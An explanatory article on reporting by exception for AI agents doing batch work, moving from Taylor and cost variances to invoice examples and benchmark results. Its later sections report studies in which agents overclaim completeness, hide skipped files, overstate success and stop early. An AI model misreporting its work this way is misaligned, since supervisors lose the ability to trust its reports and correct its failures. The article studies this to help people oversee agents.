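# Management by exception for AI agents doing batch work: what summary counts hide and how to set reporting thresholds

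## Reporting by exception and how it applies to an agent's batch run

Management by exception means reporting to a supervisor only the results that differ from a set expectation by more than a set amount. The other results stay in the files, and the supervisor assumes they went as planned. The practice comes from factory management and cost accounting in the early twentieth century. It now also applies to AI agents, which *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes as systems that pursue goals by acting, rather than only answering or asking permission at each step. An agent can work through a batch of invoices or support tickets and then send its user a line such as "47 of 50 done". The user learns that three items need attention and has to assume that the other 47 are in order.

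"Management by exception" has two other meanings. The first is a style of leadership. According to *Leadership as a determinant of need fulfillment*, Bass and Avolio split it into an active form, where the leader monitors performance and gives feedback throughout, and a passive form, where the leader waits for problems to become critical. The second is a way of supervising automation in which the machine acts unless a human vetoes the action in time. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, a 1999 study of air traffic control, Dekker and Woods follow the engineer Thomas Sheridan in listing it as one of ten levels of control.

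### Taylor's exception principle

Frederick Winslow Taylor, an American engineer who timed and reorganised factory work, called the practice the "exception principle". *Shop Management* (1903), his paper for the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, offers it as a remedy for the manager who is "fairly swamped at his desk with an ocean of letters and reports", and who puts his initials or stamp on every one and feels that he is keeping in close touch with the business. The practice predates his paper. Dekker and Woods find parts of it in Towne's writing of 1886, and Taylor himself remarked that some managers already used it without seeing it as a general principle.

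Under the exception principle, the manager receives only condensed reports, which always compare current figures with past averages or standards. An assistant reviews these reports first and marks "both the especially good and especially bad exceptions". The manager can then get a full view of progress in a few minutes and spend the rest of the day on policy and on studying the character and fitness of his important subordinates.

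The summaries leave out individual letters and reports, but Taylor wanted them to cover every element of the management of the business. A department with nothing unusual to report still had its figures in the summary, and the assistant had still looked at them.

In Taylor's system, such figures came from time cards that workmen filled in themselves, which he thought better and cheaper than sending a timekeeper round the shop. Each card then went through the route clerk, the balance clerk and the cost clerk before reaching the pay sheet. If information was missing, the card went back to the workman, who wasn't paid until he supplied it. So each workman reported on his own work, but other people handled his card afterwards, and the risk of delayed pay gave him a good reason to fill it in properly.

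### Standard costs and variances

Taylor's assistant still needed a way to decide what was exceptional. Cost accountants supplied one with the standard cost, the amount that management expects one unit of a product or service to cost. They call the difference between the actual and expected amounts a variance, which is unrelated to variance in statistics. Once every expense has a standard, the exceptions can be found largely by calculating these differences.

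Harrison (1921), in *Cost Accounting to Aid Production*, argued that reporting by exception should replace the monthly statements of the day, which ran to hundreds or thousands of figures. Most of these statements listed spending without a standard, so an executive could only compare each line with the month before. Harrison's replacement fitted on one sheet of letter paper and needed at most fifty figures. It gave the total actual cost, the total standard cost and the difference, broken down by causes such as wage rates, idle time and the price of supplies. Increases in cost appeared in red ink. More detailed statements accompanied the sheet, so an executive who noticed a rise in salaries could look up which departments and positions had caused it.

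Harrison wanted executives to spend "no more time on the normal than is necessary to establish the fact" that it is normal. They would spend less time on it than before, but still some, because an expense counts as normal only after a person or procedure has compared it with its standard.

The textbook chapter *How Do Managers Evaluate Performance Using Cost Variance Analysis?* works through the arithmetic for a company called Jerry's Ice Cream. A gallon should take 2 pounds of materials at $1 a pound, so the standard cost of materials is $2 a gallon. The company planned to sell 200,000 gallons and sold 210,000. Its accountants therefore scale the expectation to the actual volume before they compare anything, since extra sales are bound to use extra materials: 210,000 gallons should need 420,000 pounds, at a cost of $420,000. In fact the company bought 440,000 pounds at $1.20 and used 399,000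 of them, which gives two variances:

- Price: 440,000 × ($1.20 − $1.00) = $88,000 more than expected.
- Quantity: (420,000 − 399,000) × $1.00 = $21,000 less than expected.

Suppose the company looks into any variance of at least 10% of the budgeted amount, which is one rule among several. The threshold for materials is then $42,000. The price variance goes to the manager and the quantity variance stays in the files.

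Labour costs at the same company show how the level of comparison can determine what gets reported. LibreTexts' *Determining Which Cost Variances to Investigate* lists a labour rate variance of $37,800 (the company paid more per hour than planned) and a labour efficiency variance of $27,300 in the other direction (the crew needed fewer hours). Both reach the 10% limit for labour, which is $27,300, so the manager hears about both. If the accountants had netted them into one labour figure, the variance would have been $10,500, under 4% of the labour budget, and the manager would have heard about neither. The netted figure is a roll-up, meaning a single figure that summarises many items, such as a total, a rate or a count. It is close to budget because the two large variances mostly cancel.

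### What the practice takes for granted

A supervisor can take a lack of reported exceptions as good news only if the expectation is sound, the report is backed by a complete record, and the threshold (the value beyond which something counts as an exception) separates real problems from normal variation.

Expectations can be badly wrong. Harrison recalled a predetermined cost for a tractor that omitted the wheels. Against that figure, every tractor would have looked too expensive, and managers would soon have learned to ignore the variance. An expectation that is too generous keeps real trouble out of the report. Taylor preferred to measure. At the Midvale Steel Company in 1883, he began timing each element of a job with a stopwatch and adding up the times, which he found simpler than searching the records of former jobs and guessing. A standard based on past results is easy to set, but it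 includes past faults. If an agent's earlier runs set aside 2% of items as exceptions and got another 5% wrong without anyone noticing, 2% becomes the normal exception rate and the expectation leaves out the 5%.

The record matters because an exception report is a selection from it. An invoice that fell out of the list before work began will never appear as an exception, because it was never processed. A complete record is also of little use if nobody compares it with what was expected. *How Do Managers Evaluate Performance Using Cost Variance Analysis?* describes a manufacturer with revenues of $30 million a year whose controller embezzled close to $1 million over three years. A forensic accountant later identified several suspicious transactions, all in the manufacturing overhead account. They had been on the books the whole time, but the company was apparently not watching that account's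 variances.

Prices and hours always vary a little, and LibreTexts points out that finding the cause of a variance takes up the time of staff, who must talk to purchasing and production. If the reporting threshold is too low, the manager has too much to read, which is the problem Taylor described, and if it is too high, real losses go unreported along with the routine variation. The threshold also needs to flag unusually good results, since Taylor asked for the good exceptions as well as the bad. An agent that finishes a set of items in a third of the usual time and reports no exceptions may have got better at the work, or it may have skipped a check.

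### A batch run by an AI agent

People who supervise agents have much the same problem as Taylor's manager. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that humans cannot approve each action once agents carry out long chains of them, and lists batch review among the alternative forms of oversight. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats the supervisor's attention as the scarce resource and considers which agents should get it.

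*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software that developers build around language models, describes three common arrangements. An agent can pause for approval before every consequential action. It can act first and submit the results for inspection. Or it can run alone and stop only at a particular signal, such as an irreversible operation or low confidence. An agent that works through a list unattended, sets aside the items it cannot handle and reports at the end combines the second arrangement with a milder form of the third, in which it stops work on one item and continues with the rest.

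A batch run is one agent task that repeats the same operation over many separate items. It starts from a manifest, which is a list of all the items, with identifiers, fixed before the run begins. The agent carries out the operation on each item through tool calls. In a tool call, the agent's language model writes a structured request, and ordinary software carries it out, for example by opening a file, searching a database or saving an entry. The model then reads the result and chooses the next call. When the agent judges that an item is finished, it marks it done and moves on to the next. At the end, it writes a final message to the person who set the task, usually including the roll-up.

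In a batch run, an exception is an item, or a pattern across items, that a person must see under the reporting rule. Dekker and Woods distinguish an anomaly, where the process departs from what people expect, from an exception, which is a judgement about how well those in charge of the process are coping with the departure. For example, a smudged invoice is an anomaly. The supervisor needs to hear about it if the agent guesses at the smudged amount, but may not need to if the agent finds a clean copy attached to the supplier's email and posts that.

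An agent's count is produced differently from a payroll program's, so reading the two the same way can mislead. In a conventional batch program, a programmer has decided in advance which conditions are failures. The same code runs on every record, and a counter goes up by one whenever the code reaches the end without an error. The program may contain mistakes, but they tend to be the same every night, and somebody can find them by reading the code.

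For each item, an agent decides how to proceed and whether the result is good enough to call "done". It then describes the whole run in its own words. A reader can't tell from the final message whether a count such as 47 came from a log kept by ordinary software or was written by the model based on whatever part of the run was still in its context.

In Taylor's shop, the workman filled in the card, clerks handled it after him, and an assistant marked the exceptions for the manager. An agent that reports on its own batch does all of these jobs. The workman also was not paid until his card was right, and the agent faces no similar check. How often agents misreport is an empirical question, but a supervisor has less reason to trust an agent's count than the same count from a payroll program.

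### An example: 500 supplier invoices

Take an invented case. A company gives an agent 500 supplier invoices and asks it to post them, which means reading each document, finding the supplier's account in the company's books and recording the amount owed. The agent works in ten lots of 50. It reports 490 invoices done and 10 exceptions. Normally 2% of this company's invoices end up as exceptions, so the results can stand beside an expectation, as Taylor wanted:

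| | Whole run | Lot 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices | 500 | 50 |
| Value | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Reported done | 490 | 47 |
| Reported exceptions | 10 | 3 |
| Exceptions expected at 2% | 10 | 1 |

The agent reports "47 of 50 done" for lot 7. Two of the three failures are $90 invoices that the agent could not read. The third is a $41,000 invoice whose supplier matches two accounts in the books, and the agent could not tell which was correct.

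Reviewing an item costs the company $4 in staff time, and an undetected error costs it $80 on average. Reviewing the full run would therefore cost $2,000, while reviewing only the ten exceptions costs $40. That saving is the reason to report by exception. The number of exceptions in the run as a whole has a variance of zero, so a manager who sees only the total has no reason to open lot 7.

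## What "47 of 50 done" leaves out

The agent reported Lot 7 of the invoice run as "47 of 50 done". The three unfinished invoices could be any of 19,600 combinations, and the report would be the same for each. Some combinations would take a clerk five minutes to fix, while others would leave a major supplier unpaid. Agents sometimes mark items done that aren't, but even if all 47 are done, the manager can't see from the count which three invoices are unfinished or how serious that is.

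### Which items failed and how much they were worth

A manager who knows that three invoices failed, but not which ones, can't fix them or tell whether the same three failed last month. Repeated failures and random ones need different remedies. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that a success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails predictably on particular tasks or at random. To measure the difference, they run each task several times and score it (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

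Suppose one agent fails on the same three invoices out of 50 every time, while another has a 6% chance of failing on any invoice. Both average 94% success, but the first scores 1 for consistency and the second about 0.77. Retrying clears most of the random failures, but a person has to handle the invoices that fail every time.

At least one small coding agent failed fairly predictably. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports that the agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each, over two sessions. It solved 83 tasks in none of the eight attempts, 10 in all eight, and 35 in only some of them. It succeeded in 103 of 512 attempts in one session and 97 of 512 in the other. From those totals, a reader would see a steady success rate of about 20%, but not that the agent never solved nearly two-thirds of the tasks.

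The count also gives every invoice equal weight. Two of the failures in lot 7 were for $90 each and the third was for $41,000, so $41,180 of the lot's $100,000 is missing from the books. By value, lot 7 is 58.8% done. The average invoice in the run is worth $2,000, so the large one counts as a single failure but is worth about as much as 20 average invoices. The whole run is 98% done by count but at most 95.9% by value, since that figure doesn't yet include the other seven exceptions. The count can also understate progress. If the two $90 invoices had been the only failures, the lot would have been 96% done by count and 99.8% by value.

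Failures are easy to weight by money because every invoice has an amount, but that can be the wrong weight. A $90 bill from a supplier about to cut off the phones matters more than other bills of that size. Failures also differ in kind, and Rabanser and colleagues contrast a harmless formatting error with the deletion of files. They keep their safety score out of the overall average because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1% would still average well.

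### How many items there should have been

The total in "47 of 50" can omit items the agent never opened. If the folder held 53 invoices and the agent never opened three of them, it finished 47 of 53, or 88.7%. Its coverage, the share of items on the manifest that it worked on, was 50 of 53. A manager can find the three unopened invoices only by checking the results against the manifest.

Agents do stop early. *OS-Marathon* (Wu, Ai and colleagues, 2026) tested computer-use agents, which work through the screen, mouse and keyboard, on 100 long, repetitive office tasks. In one task, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had to enter five supporting files into an insurance claim form. It entered two, then moved on to the email that was meant to go out with the finished form. If it had reported only on the files it had handled, it could truthfully have written "2 of 2 done".

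Wu and colleagues attribute such failures partly to agents working through items in no fixed order, which made it hard to check that they had covered everything. An agent can also misread a message about one invoice, such as "Invoice submitted successfully", as confirmation that the whole job is finished.

The 47 can also be wrong, even when the work on each record is right. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave the small open model Qwen3-8B a ledger of 400 records, one at a time. For each record, the model had to write a running count, copy a code, add two numbers and flag the record if it had already seen it. Without irrelevant text, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs on each of two machines. On one machine, 5,072 of 8,000 lines had the wrong count,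 while the error rate for codes and sums stayed below 1%.

In a further test, Serval added 10 to the count partway through, and the model carried the error forward in all 20 runs. When reminded of the true count before each record, it corrected the error within two steps. Larger models, or ones that reason before they answer, may keep count better than Qwen3-8B did, but it's easier to have ordinary software do the counting than to test whether they do.

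Serval's model also began to mistake new records for repeats. It did so with one of 3,860 new records in the first 200 steps and with 39 of 3,740 afterwards. An agent with this fault would skip genuine bills as duplicates on an invoice run, and a reader who saw only the count couldn't tell whether "done" included them.

### Where the failures fall and what caused them

The run as a whole had 10 exceptions in 500 invoices, exactly the 2% that the company expected. But suppose that 16 of the invoices are in a foreign currency and that 8 of the 10 exceptions are among them. Then half of the foreign invoices failed, compared with 2 of the other 484, or 0.4%. The agent handles domestic invoices almost perfectly, but the company shouldn't trust it with foreign ones. That is a much easier problem than a 2% failure rate spread over all the invoices, because a clerk can review all 16 foreign invoices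 for $64.

To notice this, someone has to break the results down by currency, so the manifest needs a few fields besides the invoice number, such as currency, supplier and document type.

Failures that share a feature often share a cause, but "47 of 50 done" doesn't show whether the three failures have anything in common. If three invoices failed because of a torn page, a mistyped account number and a server timeout, each needs its own small repair, and there is no particular reason to expect more failures. If all three failed because of one supplier's new invoice layout, a single fix would resolve them, but every later invoice from that supplier will fail until someone makes it.

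One job in *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how far a single mistake can spread. The benchmark has agents carry out 106 jobs in working business software and checks each result against a list of weighted requirements. In this job, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had to create a customer in an accounting program for a company called Arcturus Digital, then record two invoices, a payment and a journal entry against it. The form accepted both companies and individuals. The agent entered the contact person's name, Elena Vasquez, as well as the company's, and the program created an individual customer under her name.

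The agent attached everything that followed to the wrong customer. One mistake caused five checks to fail: the check for the company and four later checks on the invoices, the payment and the balance. The company check was worth 1 of the 33 points and the other four were together worth 9, so a reader who ranked failures by points would have started with the consequences instead of the cause. The program's balance report didn't reveal the mistake, because it listed "Elena Vasquez (Arcturus Digital)" with the expected $55,000.

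Recording only one reason per failed item can hide causes too. Serval's original scoring program gave each line a single error label and ranked counting errors above errors in the record. Once the count was off, every later line was labeled "counter", which hid any mistakes in the sums. Serval had to score each component separately to see them. An exception log with one "reason" field has the same weakness. If it lists an invoice only as unreadable, someone may replace it with a clean copy and then see it fail again because its supplier also matches two accounts.

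### How the error rate can fall while the work gets worse

A comparison of totals from month to month can point in the wrong direction. Suppose the company checks every invoice for two months and sorts them into easy and hard ones:

| | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy invoices | 4 errors in 400 (1%) | 9 errors in 450 (2%) |
| Hard invoices | 20 errors in 100 (20%) | 12 errors in 50 (24%) |
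| All invoices | 24 errors in 500 (4.8%) | 21 errors in 500 (4.2%) |

A manager who follows the overall rate sees an improvement, even though the agent got worse at both kinds of invoice. The overall rate is the average of the two group rates, weighted by group size. It was 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20% = 4.8% in month 1 and 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 24% = 4.2% in month 2. The share of hard invoices halved, which lowered the average more than the agent's worse work raised it.

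The effect is called Simpson's paradox, after the British statistician Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. According to *When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025), Simpson did not consider it a paradox. The name came in the 1970s, when others rediscovered the effect and found that it contradicted their intuition about averages.

The remedy is to scale the expected errors to the month's invoices, much as the accountants at Jerry's Ice Cream scaled the materials budget to the gallons actually sold. At month 1's error rates, month 2's invoices would have produced 14.5 errors (1% of 450 plus 20% of 50). The agent made 21, about 45% more than expected, even though that was three fewer than the month before.

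If the groups are very small, their rates will jump around from month to month by chance. It's also safer to group items by features known before the run, such as currency or supplier, because an agent that labels an invoice "hard" after failing on it builds the result into the grouping.

*Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) reports a milder version of this problem. It tested whether training a language model to be fairer about one attribute makes it less fair about others. There was no such effect on average across all contexts, but in ambiguous contexts, fairness declined significantly for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability status.

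### From one invoice to a whole run

A success rate per item is also a poor guide to whether a whole run is free of errors. If an agent gets each invoice right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets all *n* right with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% per invoice, it gets a whole batch of 50 right 0.99⁵⁰ = 60.5% of the time and a whole run of 500 right about 0.7% of the time, even though the run of 500 would contain only five errors on average. The agent would need to get 99.86% of invoices right for an even chance of a flawless run of 500, and about 99.99% for a 95% chance.

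Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find how many steps an agent can complete with probability *s* of making no mistake: ln(*s*)/ln(*p*). With *s* at 50%, an agent that is 99% reliable per step manages about 69 steps, and one that is 99.9% reliable manages about 693. Small gains in reliability per item therefore make a large difference in long runs.

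The analysis assumes that a single error ruins the task, but in an invoice run, one wrong entry usually leaves the other 499 right. The chance of a flawless run matters when someone uses the result as a whole, for example in accounts that have to balance or a payment file the bank will reject if any line is wrong.

The formula also assumes that every item is equally likely to go wrong and that errors are independent. Usually neither is true, and unequal risks and related errors shift the result in opposite directions.

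At the same average accuracy, flawless lots are rarer when some invoices are harder than others. Suppose that in a lot of 50, 49 invoices always come out right and one comes out right half the time. The average is still 99%, but only 50% of lots are flawless, compared with 60.5% if each invoice independently had a 99% chance of coming out right.

If errors share a cause, flawless lots become more common. Suppose the agent starts one lot in ten with a wrong setting and gets 10% of that lot's invoices wrong, but makes no errors in the other lots. Average accuracy is again 99%, but 90% of lots are flawless. If each lot has its own one-in-ten chance of going bad, the whole run is flawless about 35% of the time, compared with 0.7% under the simple formula. But a bad lot contains five errors on average, and a manager who opens one or two lots will probably see none of them.

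Treating agents' errors as independent is sometimes a fair approximation. In an experiment in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), a team succeeded only if all ten of its agents took the right final action, which each agent did 96% of the time. If their errors were independent, 66.5% of teams would be expected to succeed, and 68.9% did.

Copies of the same model can fail together. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested three copies of a model as observers of a teammate in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. All three were wrong together far more often than they would be if their errors were independent. This is partly because some teammates are hard for any observer to read. After adjusting for this, copies of Claude Opus 5.5 still failed together 1.66 times as often as expected, while copies of GPT-5.4-mini did so no more often than expected.

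One error can also lead to the next. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running sum of numbers from a list, and planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more wrong answers they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem.

Reasoning doesn't help if the errors spread through a shared file or form. When Wu and colleagues split each job so that a fresh agent handled each item, the share of items handled correctly fell from 25.3% to 16.0%. In one run, an agent deleted receipts that earlier agents had uploaded and couldn't find the file it needed to upload again. The next agent found the form already filled in, uploaded its own receipt and reported its item complete. Invoices that each have their own record in the books are better protected than receipts on a shared form, but they still rely on the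 same supplier list and exchange rates.

### Benchmarks that score items and whole jobs separately

A few benchmarks report both how many items an agent gets right and how many jobs it gets entirely right. The two figures can differ greatly.

*Staying on Task* (Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg, September 2026) introduced one called Long-Transduction. A model receives a document with hundreds or thousands of records and has to apply the same simple operation to each, such as working out a sum, sorting a short list of identifiers or looking up a pair of words. The longest documents come to about 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), counting input and output. Of the seven models tested at every length, DeepSeek V4 Flash did best on these longest documents. It got 55.4% of records right on average, but only 41 of 240 documents (17.1%) wholly right. Four of the seven models got no document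 wholly right at that length.

Given the average, 41 is surprisingly high. If errors were independent, a model that got 55.4% of records right would complete a document of just 100 records less than once in 10²⁵ attempts. The errors must have been heavily concentrated in some documents. Differences between tasks explain part of this, since DeepSeek got 96.1% of records right in arithmetic but only 26.2% in rearranging tables.

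Three things lowered the scores:

- **Length.** DeepSeek got 90.9% of records right in documents of 4,000 tokens. Averaged over all models, scores fell by 62.8% between the shortest and longest documents.
- **Difficulty.** Making each record more complex, for example by adding more numbers to a sum, lowered scores by 39.9%.
- **Missing IDs.** Removing the record numbers lowered scores by 16.2% in arithmetic, 64.3% in sorting and 66.4% in word lookup. Models did better on shuffled records with numbers than on ordered records without them.

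Part of the last effect comes from the scoring, which matches unnumbered lines by position, so one missing line can make all the later ones count as wrong. But the same misalignment occurs when someone pastes a column of 499 results next to a list of 500 invoices. Wrong output could also look right in the sorting task, where models often produced a correctly sorted list of the wrong identifiers.

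These percentages are a poor guide to how a good invoice agent would perform. The models were all open-weight, so anyone can download them. They ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, and had to write the whole output in one go without tools. Willette and colleagues left closed models out of the comparison because, in trial runs, they often declined the task, stopped early or asked for clarification. An agent that opens one invoice at a time and saves each result avoids many of these difficulties. *Staying on Task* recommends giving each item a stable ID and saving the output in small chunks, and that advice still applies.

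OS-Marathon is closer to office work, because its agents operate real programs. It scores single form fields, items (such as one receipt with every field correct) and whole tasks:

| | Fields | Items | Whole tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with native computer use | 68.3% | 51.4% | 11.5% |
| Agent S2.5 with GPT-5 | 33.5% | 23.4% | 2.8% |
| UiPath with Claude Opus 4.5 | 31.9% | 16.4% | 0.6% |
| People | 88.4% | 80.5% | 82.6% |

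68% and 12% are both accurate figures for how much of GPT-5.4's work was right. Whole tasks also include closing steps, such as filling in a summary or sending the finished form, which the agents often skipped.

People completed about the same share of whole tasks as of items, which suggests that their mistakes were concentrated in a few tasks, while the agents made mistakes in almost every task. The comparison is rough because the human task figure is higher than the item figure, which would be impossible if both used the same weighting and checks.

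SaaS-Bench has a similar gap. Claude Opus 4.7, the highest scorer, earned 43.9% of the available points but completed only 3.8% of the jobs.

Newer models have narrowed the gap in some kinds of work. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on business tasks of increasing size. In the finance tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol met 93.7% of the goals within tasks at the smallest size and 85.8% at the largest, while the share of tasks it completed fell from 66.7% to zero. A manager who saw only the percentage of goals met would have noticed a drop of about eight points and missed that the model completed none of the largest tasks.

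xAI's Grok 4.6 did best overall and completed 52.4% of the largest tasks. In document publishing, it completed all 150 tasks, at every size. Long runs don't have to end in failure, then, but success in one kind of work is weak evidence about another: the same model completed only 20% of the largest finance tasks.

Early stopping remained common. Liu and colleagues looked at runs in which the agent submitted a final answer that failed. In 2.4% of these runs at the smallest size and 54% at the largest, the agent stopped after meeting less than a quarter of its goals and using less than half of its permitted tool calls.

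### When a bare count is enough

A bare count is enough if the missing details would not change what the reader does. Suppose an agent resizes 50 photographs for a website, and ordinary software checks the finished files against the original list. The photographs matter about equally, a failure does no harm, and a script will retry the three that are missing. An owner who reads "47 of 50 done" only needs to wait a few minutes.

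"500 of 500 done" also leaves the reader with fewer questions than "490 of 500", provided that software produced the count and compared it with the manifest. The reader doesn't have to ask which items failed or how much they were worth, because none did. The count doesn't show whether the 500 results are correct.

Supplier invoices rarely meet these conditions. The largest failure in lot 7 was worth more than 450 times as much as either of the others, and a person has to resolve it. A slightly longer summary would include most of what the count leaves out: "47 of 50 invoices posted, worth $58,820 of $100,000; two $90 invoices are unreadable, and one for $41,000 matches two supplier accounts." If it also listed the three invoice numbers, a clerk could start work on the failures.

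## Whether an agent's "done" can be believed

When an agent reports "47 of 50 done", the 47 is often a count of its own claims about individual invoices, including any false ones. A false claim also keeps a failed invoice off the list of exceptions, so an agent that hides its failures can look better than one that reports them. Suppose one agent fails on 20 of 500 invoices and reports all 20, while another fails on 30 and reports only 5. The second agent reports 495 done and the first reports 480, although the second posted ten fewer invoices. If each undetected error costs $80, the second agent's 25 unreported failures would cost the company $2,000, as much as reviewing all 500 invoices.

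### Three errors that a count can hide

An invoice that the agent counts as done may have gone wrong in one of three ways:

| Error | Example | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Not attempted | The agent never opened the invoice | No tool call for that invoice |
| Attempted and failed | The accounting program rejected the entry | An error message and no entry in the books |
| Finished with a wrong result | The agent posted $1,450 as $1,540 | An entry that doesn't match the document |

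Skipped and failed invoices are false successes, items that the agent reports as done when the records show they are not. A wrong entry is harder to find because the log shows a successful call and the books contain an entry for the invoice, so someone has to compare the entry with the invoice itself.

The repairs differ too. A clerk can process a skipped invoice, but has to find out why the program rejected a failed one before trying again. If an invoice was posted with the wrong amount, the clerk has to correct the existing entry, since posting it again would create a duplicate.

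### What agents claim about files they never opened

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how often agents skip part of a job and then present it as complete. Their test suite, OverclaimBench, has five scenarios, and in each the agent must review a collection of files and write a one-page brief:

- a security audit of a billing service (100 files)
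- a security review of an infrastructure configuration (100 files)
- a decision on whether to release a payments service (221 files)
- a check of mathematical proofs before sign-off (240 files)
- a work plan based on a software team's backlog (519 documents)

Each collection contained one to four planted defects, such as a backup job that reports success while failing. The researchers didn't break any tools or withhold any files, and every collection fitted within every model's context window. The prompt asked the agent to explain how it had scoped its review, so it had an obvious place to mention anything it had skipped.

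Smyth and colleagues ran twelve models 20 times on each scenario. The eight proprietary models ran in their developers' command-line tools, and the four open-weight models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code scenarios, which left 1,140 runs.

Ordinary software worked out which files each agent had seen. A file counted as touched if the output of a tool call contained at least one line that appeared in no other file. Seeing the file's name wasn't enough, but seeing one line out of a hundred was. An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the list of untouched files with the agent's final message and saved report. It sorted the incomplete runs into three groups:

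- **Overclaim:** the agent claimed to have read files in full, although it had not touched at least one of them.
- **Omission:** the agent made no such claim but didn't disclose the gap.
- **Admission:** the agent disclosed that its review was incomplete.

The researchers call a run misleading if it is an overclaim or an omission, whether or not the agent meant to deceive anyone.

| Outcome | Runs | Share of all runs | Share of incomplete runs |
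|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | |
| Admission | 152 | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Omission | 213 | 18.7% | 27.5% |
| Overclaim | 409 | 35.9% | 52.8% |

Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs, and 80.4% of those runs were misleading. That share ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no more likely to disclose a gap.

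Opus 5's misleading runs were all explicit overclaims, while Grok 4.6's were mostly omissions. Grok 4.6 overclaimed in 9.8% of its incomplete runs and did not mention the unfinished work in 65.9%. For a supervisor who reads only exceptions, an omission does as much harm as a false claim.

Agents falsely claimed completeness in 409 runs. Even if they also claimed it in all 366 runs that touched every file, a person who received a report claiming completeness would have found the claim true only 47% of the time (366 of 775).

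A run can touch a file without reading all of it. Only 19.3% of runs read every line that the researchers could track. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of those lines.

### Missed defects

The false claims often hid real problems. Agents that overclaimed missed 720 of 1,237 planted defects (58.2%), compared with 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) for agents that touched every file. Agents that didn't mention the gap missed 42.0%. Agents that admitted it missed the most, 76.8%, but their users knew the review was incomplete.

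Part of the difference may come from the mix of scenarios. Admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were also harder to spot, and pooling scenarios can distort a comparison just as pooling easy and hard invoices can. The link between reading the relevant lines and finding a defect is much clearer. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the lines needed to identify it had appeared in their tool results, and 1.8% of the time otherwise.

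Agents still failed to report about one in six of the defects they had in front of them. To investigate, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof and asked for the usual sign-off. When the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step correctly without mentioning the change. It also wrote that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one without any. Smyth and colleagues suspect that the model reconstructed a familiar argument instead of checking the one in the file, but they did not test this.

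An invoice agent could make a similar mistake with a supplier that usually bills $1,200 a month. If this month's invoice is for $2,100, the agent might open it, post $1,200 and report that it had checked the amount. A log of which files the agent opened would not reveal the error.

### Handing work to subagents

A natural remedy for skipped files is to divide the work among subagents, which are further agents that the main agent starts and gives part of the job. Smyth and colleagues tested this with six Claude and GPT models in another 1,200 runs. They required subagents in half of the runs and prohibited them in the other half:

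| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete runs | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Misleading share of incomplete runs | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading share of all runs | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Subagents clearly improved the reviews. Users would also have received fewer misleading reports overall, because more runs were complete. But when a run was incomplete, the main agent was less likely to admit it. It did so in 66 of 342 incomplete runs without subagents and in only 12 of 195 with them. The change came from the Claude models, where the share of incomplete runs with misleading reports rose from 65% to 88%. For the GPT models, that share was above 90% with and without subagents.

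The experiment doesn't explain the change. The main agent may know less about what its subagents skipped, since it works from what they send back. The gaps that remain when several agents share the work may also be smaller and easier to overlook. In either case, a coordinating agent that adds up the counts from ten batches of invoices will include any false counts in its total.

### How far the OverclaimBench rates apply elsewhere

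These rates come from demanding reviews and probably overstate how often the behaviour occurs in simpler work. Smyth and colleagues used large collections, nested folders and defects spread over several files, partly because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. Twenty runs of a scenario show how much one model's behaviour varies, but five scenarios are a small sample of the work people give to agents.

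False claims of completion are also easier to catch in invoice posting than in file review, though the agent may be just as likely to make them. Ordinary software can compare the books with the manifest and find invoices that the agent never posted. A one-page brief, however, looks much the same whether the agent read 519 documents or 400.

### What coding agents misreport in everyday work

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines real work instead of test scenarios. It draws two separate samples from SWE-chat, a collection of logged conversations between software developers and coding agents.

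The first sample shows what kinds of false claims agents make. The researchers started with 1,221 passages that an earlier study had labelled as inaccurate self-reporting. They kept cases in which a user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted or corrected the problem, which gave them 395 claims. Two of the researchers independently compared each claim with the agent's record of commands and results. They were able to classify 339, some of them in more than one category:

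| Type of false or unsupported claim | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 | 69.3% |
| Misreported observations, such as a wrong count | 45 | 13.3% |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% |
| Evidence that belonged to another source, object or version | 28 | 8.3% |

In 110 of the overstated successes, the agent said something was complete when a required part was missing. In another 71, the agent said a program would work under conditions the program didn't handle, and in 56, the agent treated an intermediate step as proof of the final result.

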